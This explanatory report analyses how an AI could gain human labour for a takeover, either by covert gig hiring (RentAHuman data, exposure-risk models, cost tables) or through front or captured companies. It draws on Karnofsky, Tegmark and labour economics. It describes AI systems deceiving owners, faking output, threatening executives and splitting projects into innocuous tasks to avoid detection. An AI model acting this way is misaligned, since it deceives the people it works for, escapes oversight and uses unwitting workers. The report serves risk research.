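# Running companies or hiring gig workers in secret: how an AI could obtain human labor on a large scale

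## What are the two routes to human labor, and what is the argument between them?

An AI system can write, calculate, send messages and move money, but it has no body, so it can act in the physical world only through machines that accept its commands or people who carry out its requests. Researchers who study AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems seize control of society against people's will, therefore ask how much human labor such a system could obtain. Some expect it to obtain little, because it would have to hire in secret. Others reply that it could run or take over ordinary companies and let them hire in public.

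### The labor limit

No major sector of the economy produces anything today without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organization that measures what AI systems can do), estimates that each would lose 100% of its output if every human were removed. Tractors and harvesters multiply a farmer's yield, she writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, but they would stand idle with no one to work them. The industries that keep an AI running also need people to mine the quartz, etch the chips and repair the power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that people already run factories and perform surgery remotely through machinery, and an AI with the same machinery could do likewise. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson therefore overstate the need for people a little when they write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". An AI would still need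 people wherever such machinery is missing or breaks.

In a published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee argued over how many people an AI would need. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She suggested that at a later stage millions of robots might do nearly everything, with only thousands of unskilled people filling the gaps, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thought it more likely that tens of millions of people would still be needed, though he did not know the exact figure. A robot may do 99% of a job, he argued, but a person has to be on the spot for the remaining 1%, whether at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole. He also pointed out that some knowledge has never been written down. If every worker in the semiconductor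 industry vanished and left the textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

If an AI needs human workers, the amount of labor it can obtain limits what it can do physically. To find out whether a project is within that limit, we can compare the human work it requires with the work the AI could obtain and direct before someone stopped it. If the AI can't obtain enough, it must drop the project, shrink it or wait for robots. The common unit is the worker-year, which is 2,000 hours of work by one person. Cotra explains that the number of people needed matters greatly for takeover, because if an AI needs a thousand people rather than a million, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern.

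How much human labor an AI needs depends on its project. Cotra and Lee were discussing "self-sufficient" AI, a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died, and few projects require more labor than that. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligent AI, suggests that such an AI might need far less, perhaps only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If so, the need for labor would hardly limit the AI. But the page doesn't explain what the assistants would do or for how long, so how plausible the claim is depends on how capable one expects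 the AI to be.

A limit stated in worker-years may also understate what a workforce can get done, because AI direction could make each hour of work more productive. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect that before capable robots arrive, AI will direct manual workers in real time, watching and listening through phones and advising each worker individually. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, with a factor of roughly two from better individual performance, three from better-run organizations, and another two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The last factor applies only to the economy as a whole, so a single AI-run employer might get about a sixfold increase on the same figures. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and derive these factors largely from the gap between average and top performers today.

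The limit may also be temporary. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes the faster view and expects robots to proliferate once AI can do humans' cognitive work.

*Memetic Judo #2* records an objection based on the same dependence, that an AI would not turn against humans while it needs them to maintain its servers and power supply. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* relays one writer's argument that this need will last, because robots able to service all the world's machines would require still more robots to service them. The objection is about an AI's motives, whereas a labor limit restricts what an AI could do whatever its motives. An AI that depends on human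 workers may also want to control them rather than leave them alone.

### Gigs and companies

Covert gig hiring means buying many small, separate tasks from people who do not know who is buying or why. For example, to have a piece of laboratory equipment installed in a rented room, an AI could pay one person to collect the key, another to receive the crate, a third to connect the parts and a fourth to photograph the result. If each task takes an hour, one worker-year requires 2,000 tasks, and the AI must advertise, explain, check and pay for each one.

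An AI could also obtain labor without paying for it. The If Anyone Builds It page lists blackmail, trickery and simply asking, and cites two cases in which language models brought people together. One planned a storytelling event and invited guests, and another caused hundreds to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that an AI can draw a crowd, but the people who came were attending an event, and nobody was directing their work over weeks or checking its quality.

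The most detailed example of the company route is fictional. *The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, describes a group called the Omegas who secretly own a powerful AI named Prometheus. They set up a media company and a network of shell companies, then recruit staff in the ordinary way. Screenwriters develop series without hearing of Prometheus. Engineers build large computing centers from its blueprints, and the people who run them believe they are operating a commercial cloud service. Scientists at several sites receive research reports that Prometheus wrote and believe they came from colleagues elsewhere. Lawyers hide the companies' common ownership behind a series of intermediaries.

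The story is a useful description of the mechanism, but it does not address whether an AI could take the Omegas' place, which is now in dispute. Tegmark did not need to answer that question, because humans are in charge throughout. They keep Prometheus off the internet, and they handle the advertising and the first recruitment themselves because they do not trust it with those jobs. Their companies also buy labor piecemeal, paying anyone in the world who sends in a newsworthy tip, so one organization can use both routes.

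### What "openly" can mean

The Omegas' engineers have contracts, salaries and a physical workplace, but they do not know that an AI designed it or what the computing is for. Whether their employer hired them "openly" depends on whether the word means that the employment is formal, that staff know an AI directs them, or that they know the purpose of the work. The debate tends to conflate these three meanings.

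| Arrangement | Is employment formal? | Do staff know that an AI directs them? | Do staff know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert gig hiring | Usually not | No | No |
| Honest AI-run business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Front company | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Captured company | Yes | Often | No, and neither do the owners |

An honest AI-run business is open in every respect. The section "Can today's AI systems run a business with human staff?" covers Andon Market, an AI-managed shop. A front company trades lawfully and visibly but hides who controls it or what it is for. It may tell its staff that they report to software and mislead them only about its purpose.

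A captured company is an existing business whose decisions come to be made by an AI that its owners believe is working for them. Nobody has to hide the AI, since the owners bought it and the staff may take instructions from it daily. The secret is that the AI no longer shares the owners' aims. Discovering that an AI manages the company would therefore expose a front company that was hiding who controls it, but would surprise no one at a captured company.

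Formal employment settles how many people an AI can direct. It does not settle how much of their work serves the AI. A simple formula keeps these apart:

usable labor = worker-years directed × diverted share

The diverted share is the fraction of a workforce's hours that the AI can put to its own purpose. Both terms are this report's own and do not come from the literature. With invented numbers, a company with 1,000 full-time staff and a diverted share of 5% would give the AI 50 usable worker-years per year. In covert gig hiring, the share is close to 100% because the AI buys only the tasks it wants, and the same 50 worker-years would take 100,000 one-hour tasks.

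The share depends on the business as well as the staff. It is high in Tegmark's computing centers, because the Omegas want the facility itself. It is lower for his screenwriters, who are there partly as cover and most of whose writing does nothing for the technical program. The formula's main weakness is that it treats every hour as equal. An hour from a chip engineer counts the same as an hour from a courier, and an hour in the right town counts the same as an hour in the wrong one.

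### Karnofsky's account of 2022

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, contains an early version of the company argument. The essay argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could still overpower them, and it goes into detail about how many such systems there could be. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. By his count, that equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. He acknowledges that the inputs are uncertain.

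These are all remote workers. He discusses how they would come to command physical things mostly in an appendix, which he calls "necessarily speculative". He expects companies to spread AI systems through the economy because doing so is profitable, until the systems take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and drones. The AIs would then need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safe from shutdown.

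He sketches several ways to get one. The AIs could recruit human allies by deception, threats or promises, give them valuable inventions, and have them rent servers and buy land. The property would officially belong to humans, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to detect. He adds in a note that an AI might manage without a human ally, by signing a contract digitally and wiring the money. Or the AIs could stay where they are and fake their output, so that a company believed they were making profits while they used its server farm for themselves. They could also threaten chief executives. He mentions unwitting people only once, as helping to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

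Karnofsky offers these as examples and does not want the argument to rest on any one of them. He does not estimate how many people the AIs would employ or how long they could do so unnoticed. He also assumes from the start that the AIs coordinate against humanity. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Cold Takes essay asked why they would, the reply was that the question was outside the essay's scope, but that AIs built by very similar processes might well share goals.

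### The reply in four premises

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls an AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument to AI takeover. He replies in general terms that an AI could use or build robots, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. The conclusion that a labor limit is no protection requires four more specific premises.

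1. Companies yield far more labor than gigs. One full-time hire brings some 2,000 hours a year, where a small task brings an hour or two.
2. An AI could control companies, either by founding a front company or by capturing an existing one.
3. The staff would serve the AI's ends. Tegmark's engineers do so without knowing it. Lee, by contrast, hopes and expects that people would refuse to live under an AI that told them through an earpiece exactly what to do, but the people he has in mind know what is directing them.
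4. Wide AI management removes the need to acquire labor at all. If AI managers, meaning AI agents that assign work to people and take part in hiring, scheduling, paying or dismissing them, already direct much of the workforce, an AI has no one left to recruit.

The company route needs the first three premises together. The first is about how many worker-years an AI directs, and the third is about what share of that work it diverts. Neither is possible without the second. The fourth premise could hold even if no AI founded or captured a company by its own efforts, since employers would have handed over the management themselves. It is close to the broader worry about a gradual loss of human control ("Would AI management across the economy make labor limits irrelevant?"). It still relies on the third premise, because people under AI management would have to do work that serves the AI and not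 their employer. Where different firms use different AI systems, it also needs the assumption that Karnofsky asked his readers to grant, that those systems would act together.

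## How much labor could secret gig hiring supply?

To hire someone for a single task, an AI must describe the task, find a person, check the result and pay. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, lists nearly the same steps: prompt, match, proof and payment. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on February 1, 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Much of the evidence on AI systems hiring people comes from this site, although an AI could also use ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork.

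Finding a worker, contracting with them, checking their work and paying them each take time and money, however small the task. Economists call these transaction costs, which are separate from the price of the work and central to the theory of why firms exist.

### The four steps and their limits

The AI must first divide its project into tasks that a stranger can do from a written description. Skill limits which tasks qualify, because a courier can follow written directions but nobody can learn to maintain a chip-making machine from a task description. Workers also need access to tools and premises. A passer-by with a phone can photograph a warehouse, but most industrial equipment is inside businesses that won't let a stranger use it for an hour.

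Mistakes in the task description are also damaging, because a worker who doesn't know the task's purpose can't notice when an instruction fails to serve it. NDTV's *Pay Anyone To Do Anything* describes an example on GO, a site where users post tasks and pay in cryptocurrency. To earn $2,400, a man in Tamil Nadu had a coin's name tattooed on his forehead as it was spelled in the listing. The payout stalled when other users argued that the listing contained a typo.

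Willing people are easy to find, but getting the work done is harder. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that the median task in its sample from RentAHuman attracted 29 applications. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes) reports that a $40 parcel collection drew 30 applicants and was still not done.

Dropouts do the most damage when tasks depend on one another. Suppose each worker has an 80% chance of completing a task, and a job requires ten tasks to all succeed at fixed times. With one worker per task, the job succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). With three workers per task, only one of whom needs to succeed, the job succeeds about 92% of the time, but the AI has to pay for three times as much labor. If the timing is flexible, the AI can instead hire a replacement after each failure, which takes an average of 1.25 attempts per task and causes some delay.

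The AI has to check physical work through photographs, videos and reports, which workers can fake. A real photograph is enough if the job was to photograph a shop sign, but it does not show whether a weld will hold. The AI can send a second person to look, but that requires another hire. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on AI agents and finds better evidence that agents have gained new ways to act than that anyone can independently verify the results. The paper presents this as a judgment about the sources it examined, not a measurement of the whole field.

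An AI with even a modest income could afford several worker-years of gig labor, but the payments would leave a record. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* reports that RentAHuman adds an 18% commission to the client's bill and offers escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the client approves the work. At $25 per task, the median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, a worker-year of one-hour tasks would cost $59,000 including commission. Under the site's terms, the client behind an agent is responsible for the agent's actions, so an AI with no client would have to invent one or use someone else's identity.

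### What 303 postings contained

Mehta and Deshkumar, independent researchers, downloaded the 303 postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. Account labels showed that 204 came from people or bots using the website and 99 (32.7%) came through software, using either an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services.

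People can use both channels too, so a posting made through software may not come from an autonomous AI. Some accounts look automated, however. The busiest posted 20 tasks under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system posted instructions for workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer.

To find abuse, the two researchers separately marked each posting as relevant to security or not. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They discussed the 24 postings they had marked differently and counted a posting as harmless if they still disagreed. They then sorted the suspect postings into six classes, with a kappa of 0.81.

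| Kind of abuse | Postings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
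| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | A request for assistance with such codes |

The classes add up to 35 postings, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive ones when testing their screening rules, so abuse made up 12% or 17% of the sample, depending on the count. They also applied the label broadly. Both marked as suspect a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold drink. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes more of what appears to be the same posting, in which an AI agent asks someone to bring its user a Pepsi. This kind of abuse is not new. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found it in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com.

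Most of these tasks were short and needed no special equipment. The interview job, estimated at 30 hours, comes closest to sustained employment. Only 14 to 25 of the 303 tasks required a worker to be physically present in a particular place, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

Workers could learn very little about who was hiring them. The poster-type field read "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through software. Posters could change their display names, and the descriptions gave instructions without stating the larger aim. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes a €9 offer to walk in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes. Someone did the task, although the posting did not explain its purpose.

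An AI on such a site can therefore keep its purpose secret without hiding that it is an AI. The artist Peter Weiler used RentAHuman to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation on RentAHuman, so they wrote seven simple screening rules. One flags postings that move the conversation or payment off the site, and another flags those that offer many openings at low pay. Tested on 303 postings, the rules caught 51 abusive ones and flagged one harmless one. They would probably do worse on new postings, because the researchers had read and labeled those 303 before writing the rules. The researchers acknowledge that a careful poster could also reword a request to avoid the rules. An ordinary request to photograph a building or receive a crate would probably pass, and a hidden project could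 consist largely of such requests.

### Registered, posted and completed

RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles, up from the 539,000 registered workers the site reported in February, and Clubic gives a figure above 800,000. Clubic points out that the count doesn't show how many people have been paid. Early reports found a wide gap between the site's claims and its activity. Landes reports that researchers found 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 people. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the site claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active AI agents, but few users seemed to have connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid.

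There are far fewer posted tasks than profiles. iProfesional reports an analysis of 779 offers in October 2026, roughly one for every thousand profiles. Of these, 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an AI. Posters choose the labels themselves, but Liteplo also says that the posters are usually people who manage or use AI agents. In-person errands made up 48.5% of the offers.

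The home page gives no figure for completed tasks. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, the 303 postings offered 12,049 places for workers, and 295 (2.4%) were filled, although their own table of fill rates gives 0.8%. Clients had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but never received a reply or payment. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) calls the platform's success symbolic for now.

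If each of the 295 filled places supplied an hour of work over two weeks, RentAHuman was providing about 4 worker-years of labor per year to all its clients together. This estimate is probably too high for February, because many of the places were for social media tasks that take seconds.

Revenue gives a higher estimate. In *RentAHuman*, the company profile published by its investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. If all of that were commission at 18%, clients would have been paying workers about $111,000 a month. At $25 for each one-hour task, that would buy the labor of about 27 full-time workers. The true figure was probably lower, since recurring revenue usually means subscriptions rather than commission. The site may have grown since, but either estimate is less than the labor of a thirty-person company.

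Ordinary freelance markets could supply more. Krook argues that an AI agent can already hire through them if a user gives it payment details or login credentials. However, iProfesional reports that Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, on September 30, 2026.

### Who would be liable?

The law also affects supply, because people may refuse unexplained errands if they could end up in court. Krook analyzes five scenarios, mainly under English law. An AI agent might exceed lawful instructions, obey a user who wants a crime committed, or act for an unknown user, for a group of users, or within a chain of other agents. For each scenario, he asks whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker would each be liable, which gives 20 outcomes.

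By his count, liability is clear in only one, that of the user who sets out to commit a crime. In another ten it depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the remaining nine the party is not liable. The gap is smaller than these totals suggest, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, which no court can currently convict, regardless of who else is guilty.

A worker's liability depends on what they knew. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime is not guilty, and the law treats the person who arranged it as the perpetrator. Krook gives the example of a man who handed his wife a poisoned apple, which she unknowingly passed to their child. The court convicted him of murder but not her. If an AI arranges the crime on its own initiative, there may be no person who is guilty of arranging it. Workers who suspect a crime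 and avoid asking questions can still be liable through wilful ignorance.

Present law therefore gives people little reason to turn down a strange but apparently harmless errand, though that could change. Krook notes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, so they would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. He proposes strict liability (liability without proof of intent) for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, which would give workers more reason to ask what an errand was for. An AI that kept its tasks and its project legal would avoid this problem.

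### A human comparison: recruited saboteurs

Russian intelligence services have recruited strangers online to commit single acts of sabotage in Europe for pay. In his report *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. His count includes attacks by people who weren't one-off recruits, and it omits attempts that nobody noticed or traced to Russia. Even so, 34 attacks in a year is a small number for a state with money and professional recruiters.

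Recruits don't reliably escape, either. British courts convicted five men of arson over a single 2024 warehouse fire in London. Neither figure measures what fraction of recruits did the job they agreed to do. The comparison also overstates the difficulties for an AI that needs only lawful errands, since collecting a parcel doesn't start an investigation as a fire does. It applies more closely to the parts of a project that are illegal or cause visible damage.

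### The chance of exposure

Suppose each one-hour task has a 0.1% chance of exposing the whole operation, independently of the others. The probability that *n* tasks all stay hidden is then 0.999^*n*. This is about 37% for 1,000 tasks (half a worker-year), 14% for 2,000 tasks (a full worker-year), and less than 1 in 10^434 for a million tasks (500 worker-years).

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the risk from harmless tasks may be much lower. Someone who phones a library about its opening hours learns only that a client wanted to know them. The errand would expose the operation only if the worker found it odd, reported it to someone who took it seriously, and gave that person enough information to connect it with other tasks. If each step had a 1% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of exposure per task would be one in a million. There would then be about a 37% chance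 that a million tasks all stayed hidden.

Researchers and the companies that run platforms might also notice. Mehta and Deshkumar used only public data to link postings by account, timing and wording, and found 55 groups of nearly identical titles. The company that runs a platform can see more than they could. An AI could vary its wording and spread tasks across accounts, but each new account adds work and another chance of a mistake.

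Exposures are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has separated its tasks so well that no single discovery can expose the operation, and a 50% chance that it has made the same error across its tasks, raising the risk of exposure to 0.2% per task. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the operation now has a 57% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 tasks and about a 50% chance through a million. The simple formula can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk that a long operation will be exposed. Dependence can also hurt the AI, since a news story about one strange errand could prompt thousands of earlier workers to compare notes.

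### An estimate in worker-years

The table shows how much labor an operation could buy before its chance of exposure reached 50%. It assumes that every task takes an hour and succeeds, that exposures are independent, and that each task costs $25 plus an 18% commission.

| Chance of exposure per task | Tasks before an even chance of exposure | Worker-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 0.35 | $20,000 |
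| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 | 35 | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 350 | $20 million |

A reasonable range for one operation over its whole life is therefore about a third of a worker-year to 350 worker-years. The low end applies if the tasks are strange or illegal, and the high end only if nearly all of them are dull and lawful. A few dozen worker-years seems a fair middle guess, but it depends on exposure rates that nobody has measured. The figures would quadruple if each task lasted four hours instead of one at the same risk of exposure, while hiring three people for every task would cut the useful work to a third. Reaching the high end would take almost 900 times as many tasks as the 779 offers in the October analysis of RentAHuman, so the AI would have to hire across much larger markets.

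Even 350 worker-years is far less than the labor of the thousands of people Cotra thought a highly automated AI economy might still need, let alone the tens of millions Lee expected. *If Anyone Builds It* suggested that a couple of laboratory assistants might be enough. That is less labor than 350 worker-years, but the assistants would need training and regular access to a laboratory, which separate one-hour errands can't easily provide.

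A small supply of gig labor could still help an AI obtain more. In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an AI agent to make money, and the agent hires people on Fiverr who set up a company for it, arrange its finances and organize its meetings. The company turns out to be a pyramid scheme, but gig workers could also help an AI set up a lawful business with its own employees.

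## Why might a company supply more labor than many small hires?

Most employers hire someone for months or years and tell them what to do each day, rather than buying each task, such as sweeping a floor, moving a crate or packing an order, from whoever offers the best price that day. Economists have proposed several explanations for this since the 1930s, all with human employers in mind. These explanations may not apply to an AI, which can search, read and write for far less money than a person can.

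### One contract in place of many

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Coase (1937) asked why anyone would set up an organization that works by orders if prices coordinate production so well. Economists of his day described prices as directing people and materials to wherever they are worth most. Inside a firm, however, a workman moves from one department to another because his employer orders him to.

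Coase argued that a buyer incurs transaction costs with every separate contract. A firm replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, in return for pay. But organizing people inside a firm also has costs. As the firm grows, its work spreads across more places and kinds of task, and the employer makes more mistakes in assigning people. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as handling it on the open market.

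AI should lower the cost of buying from outside the firm. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. For a home repair, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, choose a tradesman and book the visit. It could also keep trying after failures that would take up too much of a person's time. The paper predicts large shifts in what firms do themselves and what they buy, and warns that easy searching can congest a market. *The Headless Firm* (2026) likewise predicts that the efficient firm will shrink, though unevenly. Both works are forecasts, and neither measures the effect on hiring people for physical work.

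AI could also make it cheaper to organize work inside a firm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that the usual limits on a firm's size seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know things they can't put into words, and mostly dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers might be able to prevent shirking, so firms might grow rather than shrink. But this argument applies fully only to a firm staffed by AI agents, because human employees such as cleaners and welders would still communicate slowly and often dislike their work.

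Coase discussed a similar case in a footnote about the telephone, which made it cheaper both to organize a firm and to use a market. He concluded that an invention makes firms smaller if it reduces the cost of using the market more than it reduces the cost of organizing. Gig hiring should scale better for an AI than it has for people, but nobody knows yet which of the two costs AI will reduce more. Transaction costs alone therefore do not show that a company would supply more labor.

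### Authority over tasks not yet specified

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes a sales contract from an employment contract and works out when a rational buyer would prefer employment. In a sales contract, the parties agree in advance on what the seller will do, while in an employment contract the worker lets the employer choose the tasks later, within limits.

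Suppose a shop is equally likely to need stocktaking or deliveries tomorrow. The task it needs will be worth $300 and the other $100, and the worker doesn't mind which they do. A contract signed today for stocktaking is worth $200 on average, while one that lets the shop choose the task in the morning is worth $300.

However, an AI that hires gig workers can also wait until morning to decide what work it needs. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) compares employment with "sequential spot contracting", in which the buyer hires afresh for each task, and finds that the market can adapt to changing needs as well as an employer can. The difference is that a contractor can refuse or ask for more money, whereas an employee has already agreed to work at a set wage.

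An example with invented numbers shows when that promise is valuable. A task is worth $120 to the buyer. It costs the worker $20 in time and effort on a good day and $60 on a bad day. The two kinds of day are equally common, and only the worker knows which it is. If the buyer offers $60, the worker always accepts and the buyer gains $60. If the buyer offers $20, the worker accepts half the time and the buyer gains $50 on average. An employer can instead pay a steady wage of $40, the worker's average cost, plus a premium that makes the job worth keeping even on bad days. The employer then gains $80 minus the premium. In Raith's model, the premium shrinks as the two sides deal more often, which favors employment for steady work.

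Now suppose ten people could do the task, each with an independent 50% chance of having a good day. The chance that at least one of them will accept $20 is 99.9%, so the buyer gains almost $100 and has no reason to employ anyone. Raith gives Uber drivers as an example of such interchangeable workers. Single errands on RentAHuman have drawn dozens of applicants, which suggests a similar market.

Employment regains the advantage when a job needs several particular people at once. One refusal can then spoil the job, so the buyer has to offer each of them enough pay to make sure they come. An AI could therefore do well buying photographs and parcel collections one at a time, but it would do badly staffing an assembly line that way.

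An AI could also exercise an employer's authority without a body. In Raith's model, no court enforces an employer's orders, and the only sanction is dismissal. Workers obey because they want to keep the job, so the employer needs to pay reliably and be able to stop paying. Simon (1991) describes a similar view from standard economics, in which workers accept a wage and agree to take the firm's orders. An AI running a laboratory could move a technician to a different instrument the same afternoon, without advertising the task or explaining its purpose. The contract would still limit what the AI could order, and a technician hired to calibrate instruments might refuse to handle explosives.

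### Monitoring and expertise

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that firms exist because it is hard to reward people for joint work. When two people lift heavy cargo into a truck together, no one can tell from the total weight loaded how hard each of them worked, so each can slack off at the other's expense. A firm solves this by appointing a monitor who watches the team and can replace its members. The monitor keeps whatever is left after wages, so they have a reason to watch carefully.

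Alchian and Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority. They compared an employer who gives an order to a customer who tells a grocer what to supply, since either, if refused, can only take their business elsewhere. Raith replies that an employee who disobeys breaks an agreement and risks losing a valuable job, while a contractor who turns down a task breaks no agreement.

An AI could monitor many teams at once, but only if it can observe their work. A company can install cameras in its own building, weigh the finished goods and test the welds. A gig buyer mostly sees what the workers choose to photograph. Monitoring by AI is therefore likely to be more useful for running a company than for hiring gig workers, at least when the quality of the work is hard to see.

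Managers' knowledge is another limit. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms have layers of experts. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rarer or harder ones to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it.

The time experts spend answering questions limits how many workers they can support. Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve nine. If an expert needs ten minutes to solve the tenth, one expert can support 48 workers in an eight-hour day, and a workforce of 1,000 needs 21 experts. If the workers are newcomers who can solve only five of their ten problems, each needs 50 minutes of expert time a day, and the same workforce needs 105 experts.

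An AI that can run many copies of itself could answer all those questions at once. This helps gig hiring most, because a gig worker is usually new to the task. But the AI still depends on the worker to notice problems and describe or film them, and a newcomer may not know that a pump sounds different from yesterday.

### Premises, training, credit and trust

Much physical work has to be done at a particular bench, kitchen or loading dock, and somebody has to sign the lease. Hadfield and Koh explain that firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, which makes both sides more willing to enter a contract. Credit rating agencies also need a legal identity to attach a record to. AI agents currently have no such registration. An AI without a company would have to use someone else's name or rely on premises and tools that its gig workers already have. A company can sign the lease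 and borrow against its equipment, and it keeps both the lease and the equipment when individual workers leave.

The law could reduce this advantage. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make AI agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or organization that is legally responsible for it. This would make secret hiring harder, because every contract could be traced to someone. The other is to give agents legal personhood and let them own assets that a court could seize. An AI could then sign contracts in its own name.

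Some investments are useful in only one business relationship, such as learning to operate a machine that only one company owns. Once one side has made such an investment, the other can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. *The Headless Firm* uses the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of this problem to argue that AI will not dissolve firms evenly. The paper is about business software that is expensive to replace because of the records it has accumulated, but the same reasoning applies to people. An AI that trained a contractor on its only furnace would then be bargaining with one of the few people who could run it. An employment contract fixes the wage in advance, although the employee can still threaten to leave.

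Training also takes up a smaller share of working time when people stay. If a job takes ten hours to learn, training takes up 0.5% of a full-time employee's first year. For a stranger hired for two hours, the training would take five times as long as the task. The AI could avoid most of the repeated training by rehiring the same gig workers, who would come to trust it to pay, as it would come to trust them to turn up. But it would then be running something close to a company. Raith notes that common legal tests lean toward classifying workers as employees, so the law might also treat these gig workers as employees.

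### A thousand worker-years by each route

A thousand worker-years is 2 million hours of labor. An AI could buy those hours as a million two-hour tasks, about 2,740 a day, or as 1,000 full-time jobs lasting a year. At $25 an hour, the wages are $50 million either way. That much labor is about three times the most that secret gig hiring seemed likely to supply, so the comparison below ignores the costs of secrecy and considers only the others.

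The table uses the 18% commission on RentAHuman and the median of 29 applications per task that Mehta and Deshkumar found there. It assumes that jobs attract as many applicants as tasks, that reading an application takes a person one minute, and that every task goes to someone new. The tax is the US employer's contribution to Social Security and Medicare, 7.65% of wages.

| | One million two-hour tasks | 1,000 full-time jobs |
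|---|---|---|
| Wages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Platform commission | $9 million | None |
| Employer's payroll tax | None, if the workers are contractors | $3.8 million |
| Applications to read | 29 million | 29,000 |
| Time for people to read them | 242 worker-years | About 12 weeks for one person |
| Payments to make | 1 million | 26,000, if paid every two weeks |
| Training, if the work takes ten hours to learn | 10 million hours | 10,000 hours |

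AI changes the comparison a lot, for example by making applications much cheaper to read. A human buyer would spend almost a quarter as much labor reading applications as the tasks supplied. If an AI could read each application for a cent, reading all 29 million would cost $290,000. A single buyer who posted a million tasks might receive fewer applications than that, which would leave even less to read.

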